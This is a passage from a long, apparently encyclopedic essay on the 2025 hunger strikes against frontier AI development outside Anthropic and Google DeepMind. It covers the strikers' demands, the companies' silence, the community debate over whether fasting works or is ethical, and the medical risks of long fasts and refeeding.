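Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. He reported no meeting with Amodei, and Morgan writes that Anthropic had not responded. In his closing message he accused the companies of conspiring against the safety of the human race, and accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting them.

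### Trazzi and Sheremet at Google DeepMind

Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud in France, had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in April 2024. He had also worked as a software engineer before he began making podcasts, short videos and a documentary about American AI policy.

He began on 5 September, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, which fits Business Insider's description of Sunday 7 September as his third day. He had come to support Reichstadter, and parts of his statement match Reichstadter's almost word for word. Reichstadter said the two had not coordinated their strikes beforehand.

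The statements differ on the harm that AI does today. Reichstadter wrote in his that people are already using AI to inflict serious damage on society, a claim Trazzi left out. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), an essay based on an interview, Trazzi said he did not believe that current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He was afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds more capable successors, and thought it more likely than not to happen before 2030.

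Sheremet, a student, travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. He asked Hassabis for the same promise Trazzi had asked for and pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Sheremet said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Sheremet's starting date is slightly uncertain. ThePrint reports that he stopped on 23 September after 16 days, so he began on 7 or 8 September, depending on whether the first day counts. The San Francisco Standard reports that he and Trazzi started together "six days prior" to an interview that weekend, but Trazzi had started at least a day before that.

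Trazzi stopped on Thursday 11 September. He said he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to end the fast. He had written earlier that he was watching his health, that medics near the site were willing to help in an emergency, and that the strikes so far had been short enough to seem relatively safe.

Reichstadter learned the news before his planned video call with Trazzi on Friday. He spoke to Sheremet instead the next morning, with a reporter listening. He advised Sheremet on nutrition and retold the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

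### Samuel Shadrach in India

Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, fasted without going to any company's offices. ThePrint introduces him as a graduate of both the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and the University of California, Berkeley, though it goes on to say that he graduated from Delhi in 2023 and attended an AI safety training programme at Berkeley. He said he was taking water, electrolytes and magnesium.

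He knew the other strikers, and ThePrint reports that he had interviewed Reichstadter for his YouTube channel. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he said he would have gone to an AI company's office if someone had solved his visa and funding problems, which he said would cost $20,000. He promised to fast for at least 18 days but not to death, and said he wanted the general public, as well as the labs, to notice the danger.

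Shadrach must have started between about 11 and 14 September. ThePrint's story put him on day 13 and Reichstadter on day 23, which was 23 September, but it also mentioned posts that Shadrach had made on a Friday, presumably the 26th. If he kept his promise, he fasted until the end of the month, but no report seems to give his last day. He wrote that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking" him. Many of the comments on his videos were about his health, and one viewer told him that the strike was not working and he should find another way.

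### What a long fast does to the body

For about the first day without food, the body draws on glycogen, a form of sugar stored mainly in the liver and muscles. As the liver's supply runs out, the body breaks down muscle protein to make sugar for the brain. Over the next few days, the liver turns more and more fat into ketones, which can replace much of the sugar the brain uses. Muscle loss then slows but continues, including in the heart. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike in Front of Anthropic Headquarters*, Wilkins described Reichstadter as "well within" this phase. That was probably true, but it is little guide to how safe he was.

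Early in a fast, the body also loses salt and water. This can make blood pressure drop sharply when a person stands up, so dizziness and fainting are common. This may be what happened to Trazzi, although his doctors' diagnosis is not public.

As the weeks pass, people become weak and cold, their pulse slows and they fight infections less well. The body's reserves of thiamine (vitamin B1) last only a few weeks if they aren't replenished, and a severe shortage can cause confusion, loss of balance and permanent memory damage. Vitamins and electrolytes reduce some of these risks, but they supply no energy or protein, so they do not make a long fast safe.

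Serious complications become much more likely after three or four weeks of fasting. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 had fasted for between 46 and 73 days, but an abnormal heart rhythm or an existing illness can kill someone much sooner. Reichstadter's 30-day fast was much shorter than theirs but long enough to be dangerous. Sheremet's 16 days carried less risk, and none of the four is known to have suffered lasting harm. Reichstadter was well enough to go hiking with Morgan some months later.

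Eating again after a fast is also dangerous. During the fast, the body's cells lose phosphate, potassium and magnesium, even while levels in the blood look normal. When the person eats, especially carbohydrate, the body releases insulin, which moves these minerals from the blood into the cells. Blood levels can then fall steeply within hours or days. This condition, called refeeding syndrome, can cause an irregular heartbeat, heart failure, seizures and difficulty breathing. Digesting carbohydrate also uses up thiamine, so a shortage that caused no symptoms during the fast can suddenly injure the brain.

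At the end of the Second World War, some starved prisoners died soon after they began to eat. British clinical guidelines consider a patient at high risk after more than ten days with little or no food, even without other warning signs. Reichstadter, Sheremet and Shadrach all fasted longer than that. A person ending such a fast needs medical supervision, including blood tests, and not just advice from another striker. None of the three seems to have said publicly whether he had this care.

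### An unconditional demand and a conditional one

Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop building frontier models, its main business, even if OpenAI and Google carried on, and then to use its resources to press for an international halt. Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company agreed to stop too, according to Trazzi's announcement, which Remmelt (2025) copied in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

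Hassabis could have made that promise without changing anything DeepMind did that day. Anthropic's usual argument about less careful rivals applied to Reichstadter's request but not to Trazzi's. Trazzi hoped that if enough company heads made the promise publicly, it would lead to a coordinated pause.

The San Francisco Standard reported that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but neither Reichstadter's statement nor his accounts of the letter included that condition.

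Trazzi's own wording also varied. His announcement was about *developing* frontier models, but he told Business Insider that he wanted Hassabis to say DeepMind would not *release* any more of them, and the essay also uses "release". A company that stopped releasing models could keep building more capable ones for its own use. Trazzi's greatest fear was of AI that automates AI research. That could happen inside a company before the public sees anything, so only a promise about development would address his fear.

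Reichstadter's position was more flexible than his public statement on LessWrong suggested. The letter's second request, a conversation, would have taken Amodei perhaps an hour, and it gradually became the practical condition for ending the strike. After a week Reichstadter told Business Insider that he would stay until the company responded to his concerns. On day nine he told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and a few days later he told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. The LessWrong statement does not mention a meeting, so people who read only that would have thought he was on hunger strike to make a company worth $183 billion shut down its main work.

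Shadrach instead wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause further AI research. Reichstadter told Zhou that he also favoured a global agreement between the superpowers. The strikers therefore had similar hopes for the outcome, but they disagreed about whether a single company, the heads of several companies together, or governments had to act first.

### Press coverage

Reichstadter posted his statement on the third day of his strike, and Futurism ran a story about him the same day. Business Insider covered both sites within the first week and then published Trazzi's essay. According to *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News also reported on the strikes. ThePrint reported that the strikers in San Francisco and London streamed their fasts online, and that their posts on X drew mockery as well as support. One user compared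 the strike to stamping one's feet at the internet.

The reports covered the strikers' reasons at length. Several quoted the 2023 statement on extinction or the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes a Telegraph story as saying that AI leaders have encouraged fears of extinction while investing hundreds of billions in new models. This was a lot of attention for four men with no large organisation behind them, and probably more than any picket of 2023 had received.

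Reporters could see that Reichstadter was outside Anthropic, but they could not confirm what he or the other strikers consumed when unobserved, and nobody appears to have checked independently. There is no particular reason to doubt the strikers, since Trazzi publicly admitted that he had fainted and stopped after a week.

Reichstadter hoped his example would move the public more than his arguments did. In the interview on day 16, he cited the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his count police had arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. He said the arrests changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. However, the Birmingham campaign had thousands of participants, and police turned dogs and fire hoses on them in front of cameras. Reichstadter was one man in a folding chair, and Anthropic could avoid a similar confrontation by leaving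 him there.

His strike did inspire a few others. Trazzi credited it as the reason for his own. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic that November. On 8 January 2026, Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the London protest.

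## Why the strikers chose Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and how the companies answered

The hunger strikers sat outside two companies with a better reputation for safety than most of their rivals. Trazzi joined an online discussion of Reichstadter's protest a few hours before beginning his own strike. He agreed that Anthropic cared more about safety than other labs did, and that at first glance it would make more sense to protest against the most reckless ones. He then gave five reasons for sitting outside Anthropic anyway. Reichstadter did not necessarily share them, but they are the fullest defence of the choice.

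### The case for Anthropic

The strikers chose Anthropic over OpenAI partly because Trazzi expected OpenAI to remove Reichstadter sooner. Stop AI had already chained OpenAI's doors shut. Reichstadter stayed outside Anthropic for 30 days, but he sat near the entrance without blocking it, and OpenAI might have tolerated that too.

Trazzi also hoped that employees would put pressure on their managers. He thought a hunger striker at the door would cause more argument at Anthropic, where many of the staff worry about safety, than at a company that cared less. His example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the largest models. Trazzi, who had made a documentary about the bill, believed that the main pressures on Anthropic over it had come from Amazon, one of its big investors, and from its own safety-minded employees. He expected an especially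 strong reaction if security guards threw Reichstadter out. Anthropic seems to have left him alone, so its staff had much less to argue about.

Trazzi also cited a recent podcast on which, he wrote, Amodei had said several times that he had done more than any other head of an AI lab to make the risks public. Trazzi thought Amodei would therefore look inconsistent if he acted against a hunger striker. Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard, "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk."

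Anthropic seemed "an odd choice" to Wilkins for a different reason. Amodei had dismissed AGI as a "marketing term". But Wilkins noted that Amodei still expected something like it, and that Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, had predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. The company had also just raised about $13 billion. Reichstadter complained that nobody could tell from its growth that its leaders were afraid. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't prove that they were insincere, because Anthropic's strategy is to do safety research on the most advanced models, which requires raising billions.

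Trazzi's fourth reason was that Reichstadter had a much better chance of meeting Anthropic's leaders than OpenAI's. Reichstadter got no meeting. Nobody tried the same thing at OpenAI that month, so Trazzi's claim is untested, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite, since Sam Altman had stopped to talk to protesters in London in 2023.

Trazzi predicted that the strike would spread to other labs, and he fulfilled the prediction himself by striking at DeepMind. Sheremet joined him there, and Elliot Callender began another strike at Anthropic that November. But the hunger strikes do not seem to have reached OpenAI, Meta or xAI that autumn.

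### The case for Google DeepMind

Trazzi thought his request to Hassabis was reasonable given Hassabis's earlier public statements about AI safety, and he thought DeepMind might agree to it. He also had friends who worked there. Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter all addressed their statements to employees as well as to managers and directors, seeking allies inside both companies.

Trazzi's plan for a coordinated pause needed several CEOs to make the promise. One participant in the online debate thought a single reply would be enough to start with, because it would make every CEO who had not replied look bad. A critic doubted that the public would judge Amodei by what Hassabis did, but conceded that a journalist might ask Amodei the same question, after which he could no longer act as if he had not noticed.

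That exception may be the most realistic part of the plan, because company chiefs find it much easier to ignore a protester outside than an interviewer. But neither chief answered during the strikes, so nobody learned whether a reply from one would have led the other to reply. Hassabis did say in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone else paused.

The two chiefs also had different powers. Amodei runs an independent company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its mission, appoints some of the directors. Trazzi later wrote that, as he understood it, the trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors alone could not dismiss Amodei, although a large majority of shareholders could change the trust. Hassabis, whom the strikers asked for a smaller concession, had less freedom to make it because he led one part of Google and answered to its chief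 executive, Sundar Pichai.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman, and that DeepMind's staff were unsure how much influence he would keep. A personal promise from him in 2025 might have meant little after that unless Google had made it too.

### Does this kind of pressure punish candour?

If protesters target chief executives who admit that AI is dangerous, others may say less about the danger. Such protests also take time and perhaps recruits from a careful company without disturbing a careless one. Anthropic has more to lose than most companies because much of the AI safety community had supported it since its founding, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, recommended that engineers apply for jobs there.

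A hunger strike may make this worse. Mikhail Samin, who had criticised the publicity for the 2024 protest at OpenAI, told Trazzi that the tactic works by making its target look like a villain if he refuses. Trazzi replied that he had never called Hassabis a villain. Another participant was willing to call some AI chiefs evil, but thought Hassabis and Amodei deserved the label less than most.

The objection has some force, but it implies that the public owes a company something for being candid. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, has more to explain than one who sincerely thinks it is harmless. Anthropic had also gained much more from its reputation than it lost from one man protesting at its door for thirty days. Fortune (2026) noted that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely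 escaped it.

Amodei did not become noticeably quieter, either. He signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, and two months later he and Altman were both calling for government intervention. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because one hunger strike was probably too mild a punishment to change what a chief executive says.

The hunger strikers did not target the least careful labs, but the wider movement did. Stop AI had concentrated on OpenAI. Morgan describes two activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion who sprayed chalk on the windows of Meta's New York offices in the summer of 2025, though their slogans were about Meta's power and its chief's politics. Futurism reported that when Reichstadter returned to Anthropic for a march in March 2026, the crowd went on to OpenAI and xAI and made similar demands there. A route like that avoids most of the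 problem because it doesn't single out the company that has been most honest.

One critic of the strike also thought Anthropic was not famous enough to attract attention. Reporters came anyway, and choosing Anthropic may have helped attract them, because a hunger strike against a company known for safety was puzzling and needed explaining.

### What the companies said

Neither company met any of the strikers' demands. Amodei did not explain himself to Reichstadter, and Hassabis did not make the promise Trazzi wanted during the hunger strike outside his office. Anthropic had not responded publicly when The San Francisco Standard visited in the second week, and Morgan wrote the following February that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded. A press office may have sent a reporter a general statement about safety, as Google DeepMind had done when PauseAI protested there in June.

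Neither man seems to have said why. A company could reasonably worry that rewarding a hunger strike would encourage other people to risk their health, or would let anyone willing to stop eating influence its research plans. These are good reasons not to change a policy under pressure, but weaker reasons to refuse a conversation. Amodei could have met Reichstadter, told him no and explained Anthropic's usual argument. Staying silent did not prevent imitation, as Callender's strike showed.

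Google had eventually named its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro after lawmakers took up PauseAI's complaint. Journalists covered the hunger strikes, but no lawmakers took up the strikers' demand. The strikers also wanted a promise about the future, which is much harder to give than a list of testers.

### What employees told the strikers

Most of what is known about employees' reactions comes from Trazzi. During his strike he wrote that people on the street, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony, had given him a lot of support. According to a forum commenter, he also posted on X that he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, whom the commenter described as only vaguely sympathetic.

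Silver was an important figure at DeepMind. He joined when it began in 2010, had known Hassabis at university, and was central to AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go. He led the company's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he had left to found an AI startup, Ineffable Intelligence. He kept building AI despite any sympathy he expressed, and there is no sign that the strike influenced his departure.

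Trazzi later went further. When he released his documentary in January 2026, he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, a report to the film's funders, he says that many of his friends at DeepMind commented on the film. He says he assumes from this that people inside the company watched it and that it put pressure on Hassabis. Some of the film's 87,000 views may well have come from DeepMind, but congratulations from friends are not good evidence of what the company's staff think.

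Trazzi is the only source for all these exchanges. He had no obvious reason to invent them, and his account of Silver was modest. The bigger problem is that employees who agreed with him were more likely to stop and talk, while those who thought the protest foolish could walk past. Platformer reported something similar at the OpenAI protest of March 2026, where people who appeared to be employees went in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact".

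Employees' sympathy also did not mean that the strike had persuaded them. A critic in the online debate pointed out that some DeepMind employees already put the risk of catastrophe higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Such employees would naturally be kind to a hunger striker and then go back to work. The critic thought the strike might at least give them an excuse to raise the subject with colleagues.

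There is less evidence from Anthropic. Reichstadter had said he was looking for ten people of integrity there, but he did not mention any conversations with its staff in his interviews with Wilkins and The San Francisco Standard.

### What employees can say in public

Employees' silence is hard to interpret because speaking up can harm them. AI companies expect their staff to keep unreleased models and internal discussions confidential, and many employees own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Until the practice became public in 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. That year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

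Some of the best-known warnings have therefore come from people leaving AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Jan Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety when he resigned in 2024, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes dissent inside the company a few months after the hunger strikes. Alexander Turner, a research scientist, was campaigning against Google's contracts with US immigration authorities and the Pentagon. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, but none of them replied. He then posted in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He believed Google frowned on organising in its large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. About 250 employees signed his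 petition within a day or two, but he told them not to share it outside the company.

Outsiders would have seen almost none of this until The New York Times reported on the petition, so the public silence of DeepMind's staff during Trazzi's strike is poor evidence that they were indifferent. It isn't evidence of hidden support either, since Turner's colleagues were reacting to a different issue and to a request from a fellow employee.

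In September 2026, after a departing researcher accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly backed him. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the departing researcher's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

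Reichstadter had told Wilkins a year earlier that no AI company had "any practical roadmap for how to control that power". Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, later said much the same in public. Nothing links his statement to the hunger strike, and he may have held that view long before Reichstadter arrived.

### Why people who share the fear stay

The strikers told staff to take the danger seriously, but many employees, including Hubinger, already did. Hubinger and Reichstadter disagree about whether a person who fears extinction should work at Anthropic or refuse to.

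The best case for staying applies Anthropic's usual argument about less careful rivals to one employee's job. If a safety researcher quit because of a hunger strike, the company would probably train its next model anyway, with one fewer person looking for dangerous behaviour. A researcher who stays can test the newest models and argue against releasing them. On this view, Reichstadter was asking the most worried employees to give up their influence.

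This is a better argument for doing safety research than for making models more capable, and the same company employs people to do both. The argument also depends on the research succeeding in time. Hubinger admitted that there was no concrete plan, which makes success harder to count on, though he could answer that the lack of a plan is why the work needs more people.

The argument also assumes that employees can influence a company from inside, and Turner's experience casts doubt on that. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen to about ten people who were very hard to replace. He tried to win the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says nothing came of it. Google signed its Pentagon deal without the restrictions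 he wanted, and he resigned.

Turner wanted Google to turn down one type of contract, a much smaller concession than a pause. He also had a staff account, a petition and lunch with the chief scientist. If that was not enough, a few sympathetic conversations on the pavement were unlikely to change what DeepMind built, unless they reached one of the few people Google feared losing.

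## The safety community's argument over hunger strikes

Some of the hunger strikers' sharpest critics feared AI as much as the strikers did. They argued with the strikers on X and, at much greater length, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They disagreed about whether fasting could help and whether anyone should encourage it. Hardly anyone in these discussions defended the companies.

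### Samin's criticism and Trazzi's answer

Mikhail Samin opened the main exchange in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, his page of brief posts on LessWrong. He praised the strikers' courage but wrote that "these hunger strikes will not work". He thought a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. He did not believe that a few outsiders could make an AI company give in by hunger striking. He called the strikers' approach "vibe-protesting", meaning that they felt frightened and powerless and had chosen an action that felt right without a theory of how it would bring about change.

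Samin talked to Guido Reichstadter before the strike at Anthropic and concluded that Reichstadter was fasting mainly because it seemed like the right thing to do in such a situation. He might have accepted that description, since his public statement urged people to act as if the emergency were real.

Michaël Trazzi, who was by then fasting outside Google DeepMind, replied that most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He was asking Demis Hassabis only for a promise to stop if the other major companies did. Trazzi said he did not feel powerless and was fasting partly to support an ally. Samin had warned that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely. Trazzi answered that Business Insider had already run two articles and that he had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours.

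Trazzi also said he had thought a lot about why his strike would do good, but he offered to explain this in person and did not set out the steps in his reply. He missed a chance to answer Samin's complaint that there were no steps. Trazzi's theory of change, described elsewhere, was that promises from several company heads could lead to a coordinated pause.

Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the companies would agree to a pause unless the US government told them to. A promise from Hassabis would therefore show where he stood but achieve little else. Samin asked why Trazzi did not demand that DeepMind ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. This was a good suggestion, since DeepMind could have made the request alone and the government could enforce a pause. Another participant, who was sceptical of the strikes, still called Trazzi's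 demand very smart because DeepMind would give up little by accepting it and campaigners would gain valuable publicity. But this is a defence of the demand as publicity, and Samin had already described it in much the same way.

Samin and Trazzi nearly agreed on a test. Samin said he would partly change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. Trazzi offered to look back at the end of the year, and a reader scheduled an email reminder for 20 December. Samin invited Trazzi to post predictions, but he does not seem to have done so. In January 2026 Trazzi presented his documentary as the best follow-up he could give Samin. The film could explain why Trazzi had gone on hunger strike, but its release did not show that the coverage had met Samin's condition.

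Historical success rates probably overstate the strikers' chances. *The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas, 2023) cites a study of thousands of hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004, 75.5% of which achieved positive outcomes. About a third of the strikes took place in prisons, where the rate was 48.6%. If both figures cover the same cases, about 88% of the strikes outside prison succeeded. Such a high rate suggests a generous definition of success or poor records of failed strikes. Many of those strikers also presumably wanted much less than an end to frontier AI development.

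A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that such protests work. The commenter was very unsure about hunger strikes, because they differ so much from those protests, but thought effective altruists were far too quick to call them useless. That uncertainty about hunger strikes is probably warranted. Samin had good reasons to doubt these particular strikes, but he stated his conclusion more firmly than the evidence allowed.

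### Whether friendly attention is enough

Before Trazzi began, another critic told him in person that if he was not willing to die, DeepMind should ignore him. If he did die, the critic argued, DeepMind should still ignore him, and the movement would lose someone who could have done more good alive. According to the critic, Trazzi essentially answered that other people might follow his example. Someone else in the discussion was unconvinced, arguing that recruits who were also unwilling to die would have no more power over DeepMind than Trazzi had, and that any who were willing would be taking a greater risk than he was.

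The critic who had posed the dilemma later partly changed their mind, writing that attention to the risks of AI might be valuable in itself if it was not completely hostile. In that case, a campaigner could rely on a few simple checks, such as whether the attention was mostly positive and whether anyone was lying or breaking the law. Trazzi had also reported friendly conversations with DeepMind employees, which was more than the critic had expected.

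Samin replied that attention was a bad thing to aim for, because people also pay attention to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots". He wanted campaigners to rely on the sound arguments and correct predictions that set them apart.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that a hunger strike can work only as a threat. A strike that doesn't change what a company does can still lead newspapers to explain why someone fears AI, as several did that September. Samin's reply is harder to answer, because nobody knows how many readers took in the arguments and how many remembered only the strike.

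### A threat or an appeal to conscience

In Faculti's *Fragility as strength* (2022), the political theorist Guy Aitchison discusses the communicative, coercive and expressive roles of a hunger strike. One fast can have all three, so a critic who judges it as coercion may reach a different verdict from an admirer who sees it as communication.

Delmas, a philosopher whose article is mainly about hunger strikes in prison, argues that sympathisers too often deny that hunger strikes are coercive. A hunger striker refuses to eat until the authorities meet his demands. Delmas calls this coercive because it puts pressure on them, but does not think that makes it wrong. Gandhi took a stricter view, condemning the fasts of the British suffragettes and Irish republicans as close to blackmail, though he regarded his own as attempts to persuade fellow Indians. According to Inquest, a publication about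 imprisonment, he fasted mainly outside prison.

The strikes of September 2025 fell on both sides of Gandhi's line between appeal and threat. Denys Sheremet set a limit of three weeks, and Samuel Shadrach ruled out fasting to death. A company has little reason to give in to someone who will soon eat again anyway, so these fasts worked mostly as appeals. Reichstadter set no end date and said he would stay until Anthropic responded. His fast was closer to a threat, although he eventually stopped without a response.

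The usual reason not to reward a threat is that others will copy it. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who called an asylum seeker's hunger strike "emotional blackmail" and warned that if he gave in, hundreds or thousands of people might start one the next day. That worry is reasonable when a tactic is easy, but few people can go without food for weeks, and an organisation can listen to a complaint without granting the demand.

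Delmas recommends that prisons treat a prisoner's hunger strike as a reason to review the complaint more quickly, as New Zealand and Norway do. Anders Breivik, who committed a mass murder in Norway, went on hunger strike to demand a better PlayStation and more adult games. On Delmas's view, the prison owed him medical supervision and a review of his complaint, but not the games.

Delmas's argument does not show that Anthropic owed Reichstadter a hearing, because it depends on conditions in prison, where inmates rely on their guards for everything and often have no fair way to complain. Delmas thinks a hunger striker outside prison needs only the ordinary right to protest, and Anthropic and Google seem to have left the strikers alone. If Anthropic owed Reichstadter an explanation, it was because the company was building something it considered dangerous to him, and he would have had the same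 claim without a hunger strike.

Saba Bazargan's *Moral Coercion* describes a more troubling kind of pressure, in which hostage-takers and people who use human shields exploit others' commitment to morality to achieve wrongful ends. A hunger striker exploits the same commitment, with himself as the hostage, but Bazargan's definition applies only if his ends are wrongful. Someone who believes that stopping Anthropic would save lives will say it doesn't apply to Reichstadter, while someone who thinks a more reckless company would take its place may say it does. The idea of moral coercion therefore can't settle the argument, because people first have to decide whether the demand is right.

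### When the striker harms only himself

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, argued that the duty not to risk other people's lives mostly doesn't apply when the life is one's own. He pointed out that medical ethics treats researchers who experiment on themselves differently from those who experiment on others. Another participant agreed that the law should leave such people alone but still wanted a strong moral rule against sacrificing oneself. This person argued that nobody should trust their own calculation that their sacrifice would be different, because so many people had become martyrs for nothing.

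None of the four strikers appears to have wanted to die, which matters morally. In *Thoughts on Hunger Strikes*, an essay about the Irish republican strikes of 1981, the Catholic theologian Herbert McCabe proposed judging whether a hunger striker is committing suicide by asking whether preventing his death would defeat his purpose. It would if he hoped to discredit the authorities by dying, but not if he meant to eat as soon as they met a just demand, however unlikely they were to do so. By this test the AI strikers were not attempting suicide, since all of them would have gladly ended their strikes if their demands had been met.

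McCabe thought it silly to call a hunger strike an act of violence, while Delmas argues that deliberately starving oneself is violence directed at oneself. The disagreement matters less in practice than whether the striker has made a free and informed choice. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), last revised in 2017, gives doctors detailed guidance on this. They should:

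- check that the striker is mentally able to make the decision and understands the dangers;
- talk to the striker in private, and make sure that neither the authorities nor friends and family are applying pressure;
- ask every day whether the striker wants to continue, and what should happen if he can no longer communicate;
- never force-feed someone who has made an informed and voluntary refusal;
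- follow current guidelines when the striker starts to eat again.

The association says that short refusals of food rarely raise ethical problems, but prolonged ones risk death or permanent damage. Trazzi's seven-day strike therefore needed much less justification than Reichstadter's thirty-day one. The association also says that hunger strikers usually lack other ways to make their demands known. But Trazzi was a filmmaker with an audience, and Reichstadter could have continued to protest in other ways. They could answer that years of warnings and pickets had not slowed the companies down.

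*Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) notes that research and guidelines deal almost entirely with strikers in detention, and argues that strikers in public places also need medical monitoring and an offer of care. Prisons normally have a doctor, but when someone strikes in public, their friends have to find one. Remmelt, who posted Trazzi's statement on the forums, advised anyone considering a strike to take vitamins and electrolytes. That was sensible but far less than the association recommends. Critics and supporters could both have insisted on a doctor without agreeing on whether the strikes were a good idea.

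McCabe also thought that the authorities faced nearly the reverse of the striker's problem, because a government that could save a hunger striker's life by making a concession needs a good reason to refuse, even if his cause is unjust. Nobody died outside Anthropic or DeepMind, so neither company faced this question in its hardest form. But even a company determined to refuse can ask whether the striker has seen a doctor.

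### Could praise lead vulnerable people to copy it?

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Reichstadter's protest was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The critic expected it to attract attention mainly from people who already agreed with him, and feared that some of them would harm themselves to get the same attention. The critic downvoted the post announcing the strike and reported it to the moderators to make it less visible.

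The first part of that prediction soon looked wrong, because newspapers covered the strikes. The second part was partly right. Trazzi began his own strike within days, and more followed. A commenter on Remmelt's post about Trazzi's strike drily called it a memorable example of one hunger strike inspiring another. Nothing public suggests that any of these people were mentally ill or that anyone had pressed them to take part. Still, Trazzi hoped that others would join, which was what the critic feared. If the movement counts new strikers as a success, its members have a reason not to look closely at who joins.

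In Samin's discussion, a participant posted extracts from Michael Nielsen's essay *The Sacrifices We Choose to Make*. Nielsen writes about Thich Quang Duc, a Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest religious persecution. Photographs of his death shocked the world, and the United States later withdrew its support from the South Vietnamese government. But the sociologist Michael Biggs has counted more than 500 such deaths over the next four decades, most or all apparently inspired partly by Quang Duc's. Nielsen thinks many of them were pointless.

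A fast of a few weeks is much milder than self-immolation, and the person fasting can change his mind every day. The history is mainly a warning about how people talk about sacrifice. According to Nielsen, Quang Duc was neither depressed nor isolated, and he made his decision with his community's blessing. Someone who reads online that a stranger is a hero for starving himself has no such community to question his reasons. Another participant in the discussion worried that suicidal people would use the risk of extinction to justify their own deaths instead of getting help.

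Hiding every post about a strike would probably be a mistake, since it would also hide the medical advice and the criticism. People can report a strike and discuss its demand without praising the fasting. The World Medical Association holds that a decision made under peer pressure has no moral force. Admiration from a small group of friends can be peer pressure, even if nobody intends it.

### What a fast proves about the striker's beliefs

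Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that people who claim to fear extinction seem insincere if they never protest. Reichstadter's hunger strike is good evidence that he meant what he said, and better evidence than a placard would be, because someone only pretending to be afraid is unlikely to go without food for 30 days. It would be weaker evidence if he had something else to gain. The critic who reported the post suggested, admittedly in a cynical spirit, that such strikes are secretly meant to prove loyalty to other radicals.

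Even a sincere fast proves nothing about AI, because people have starved themselves for causes that contradict one another. Samin similarly argued that most people can already imagine someone being terrified of AI, but are less likely to know that scientists think it might kill everyone, or why. A hunger strike does not teach them this by itself.

The AI hunger strikes again compare unfavourably with those in prison. Detention Landscapes, a project about immigration detention, argues that detainees who refuse food draw attention to the violence they already suffer in confinement. Reichstadter's hunger was his own choice and did not resemble anything Anthropic might do to him, so he needed a blackboard, a written statement and sympathetic reporters to connect the two.

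### Does it make the cause look unstable?

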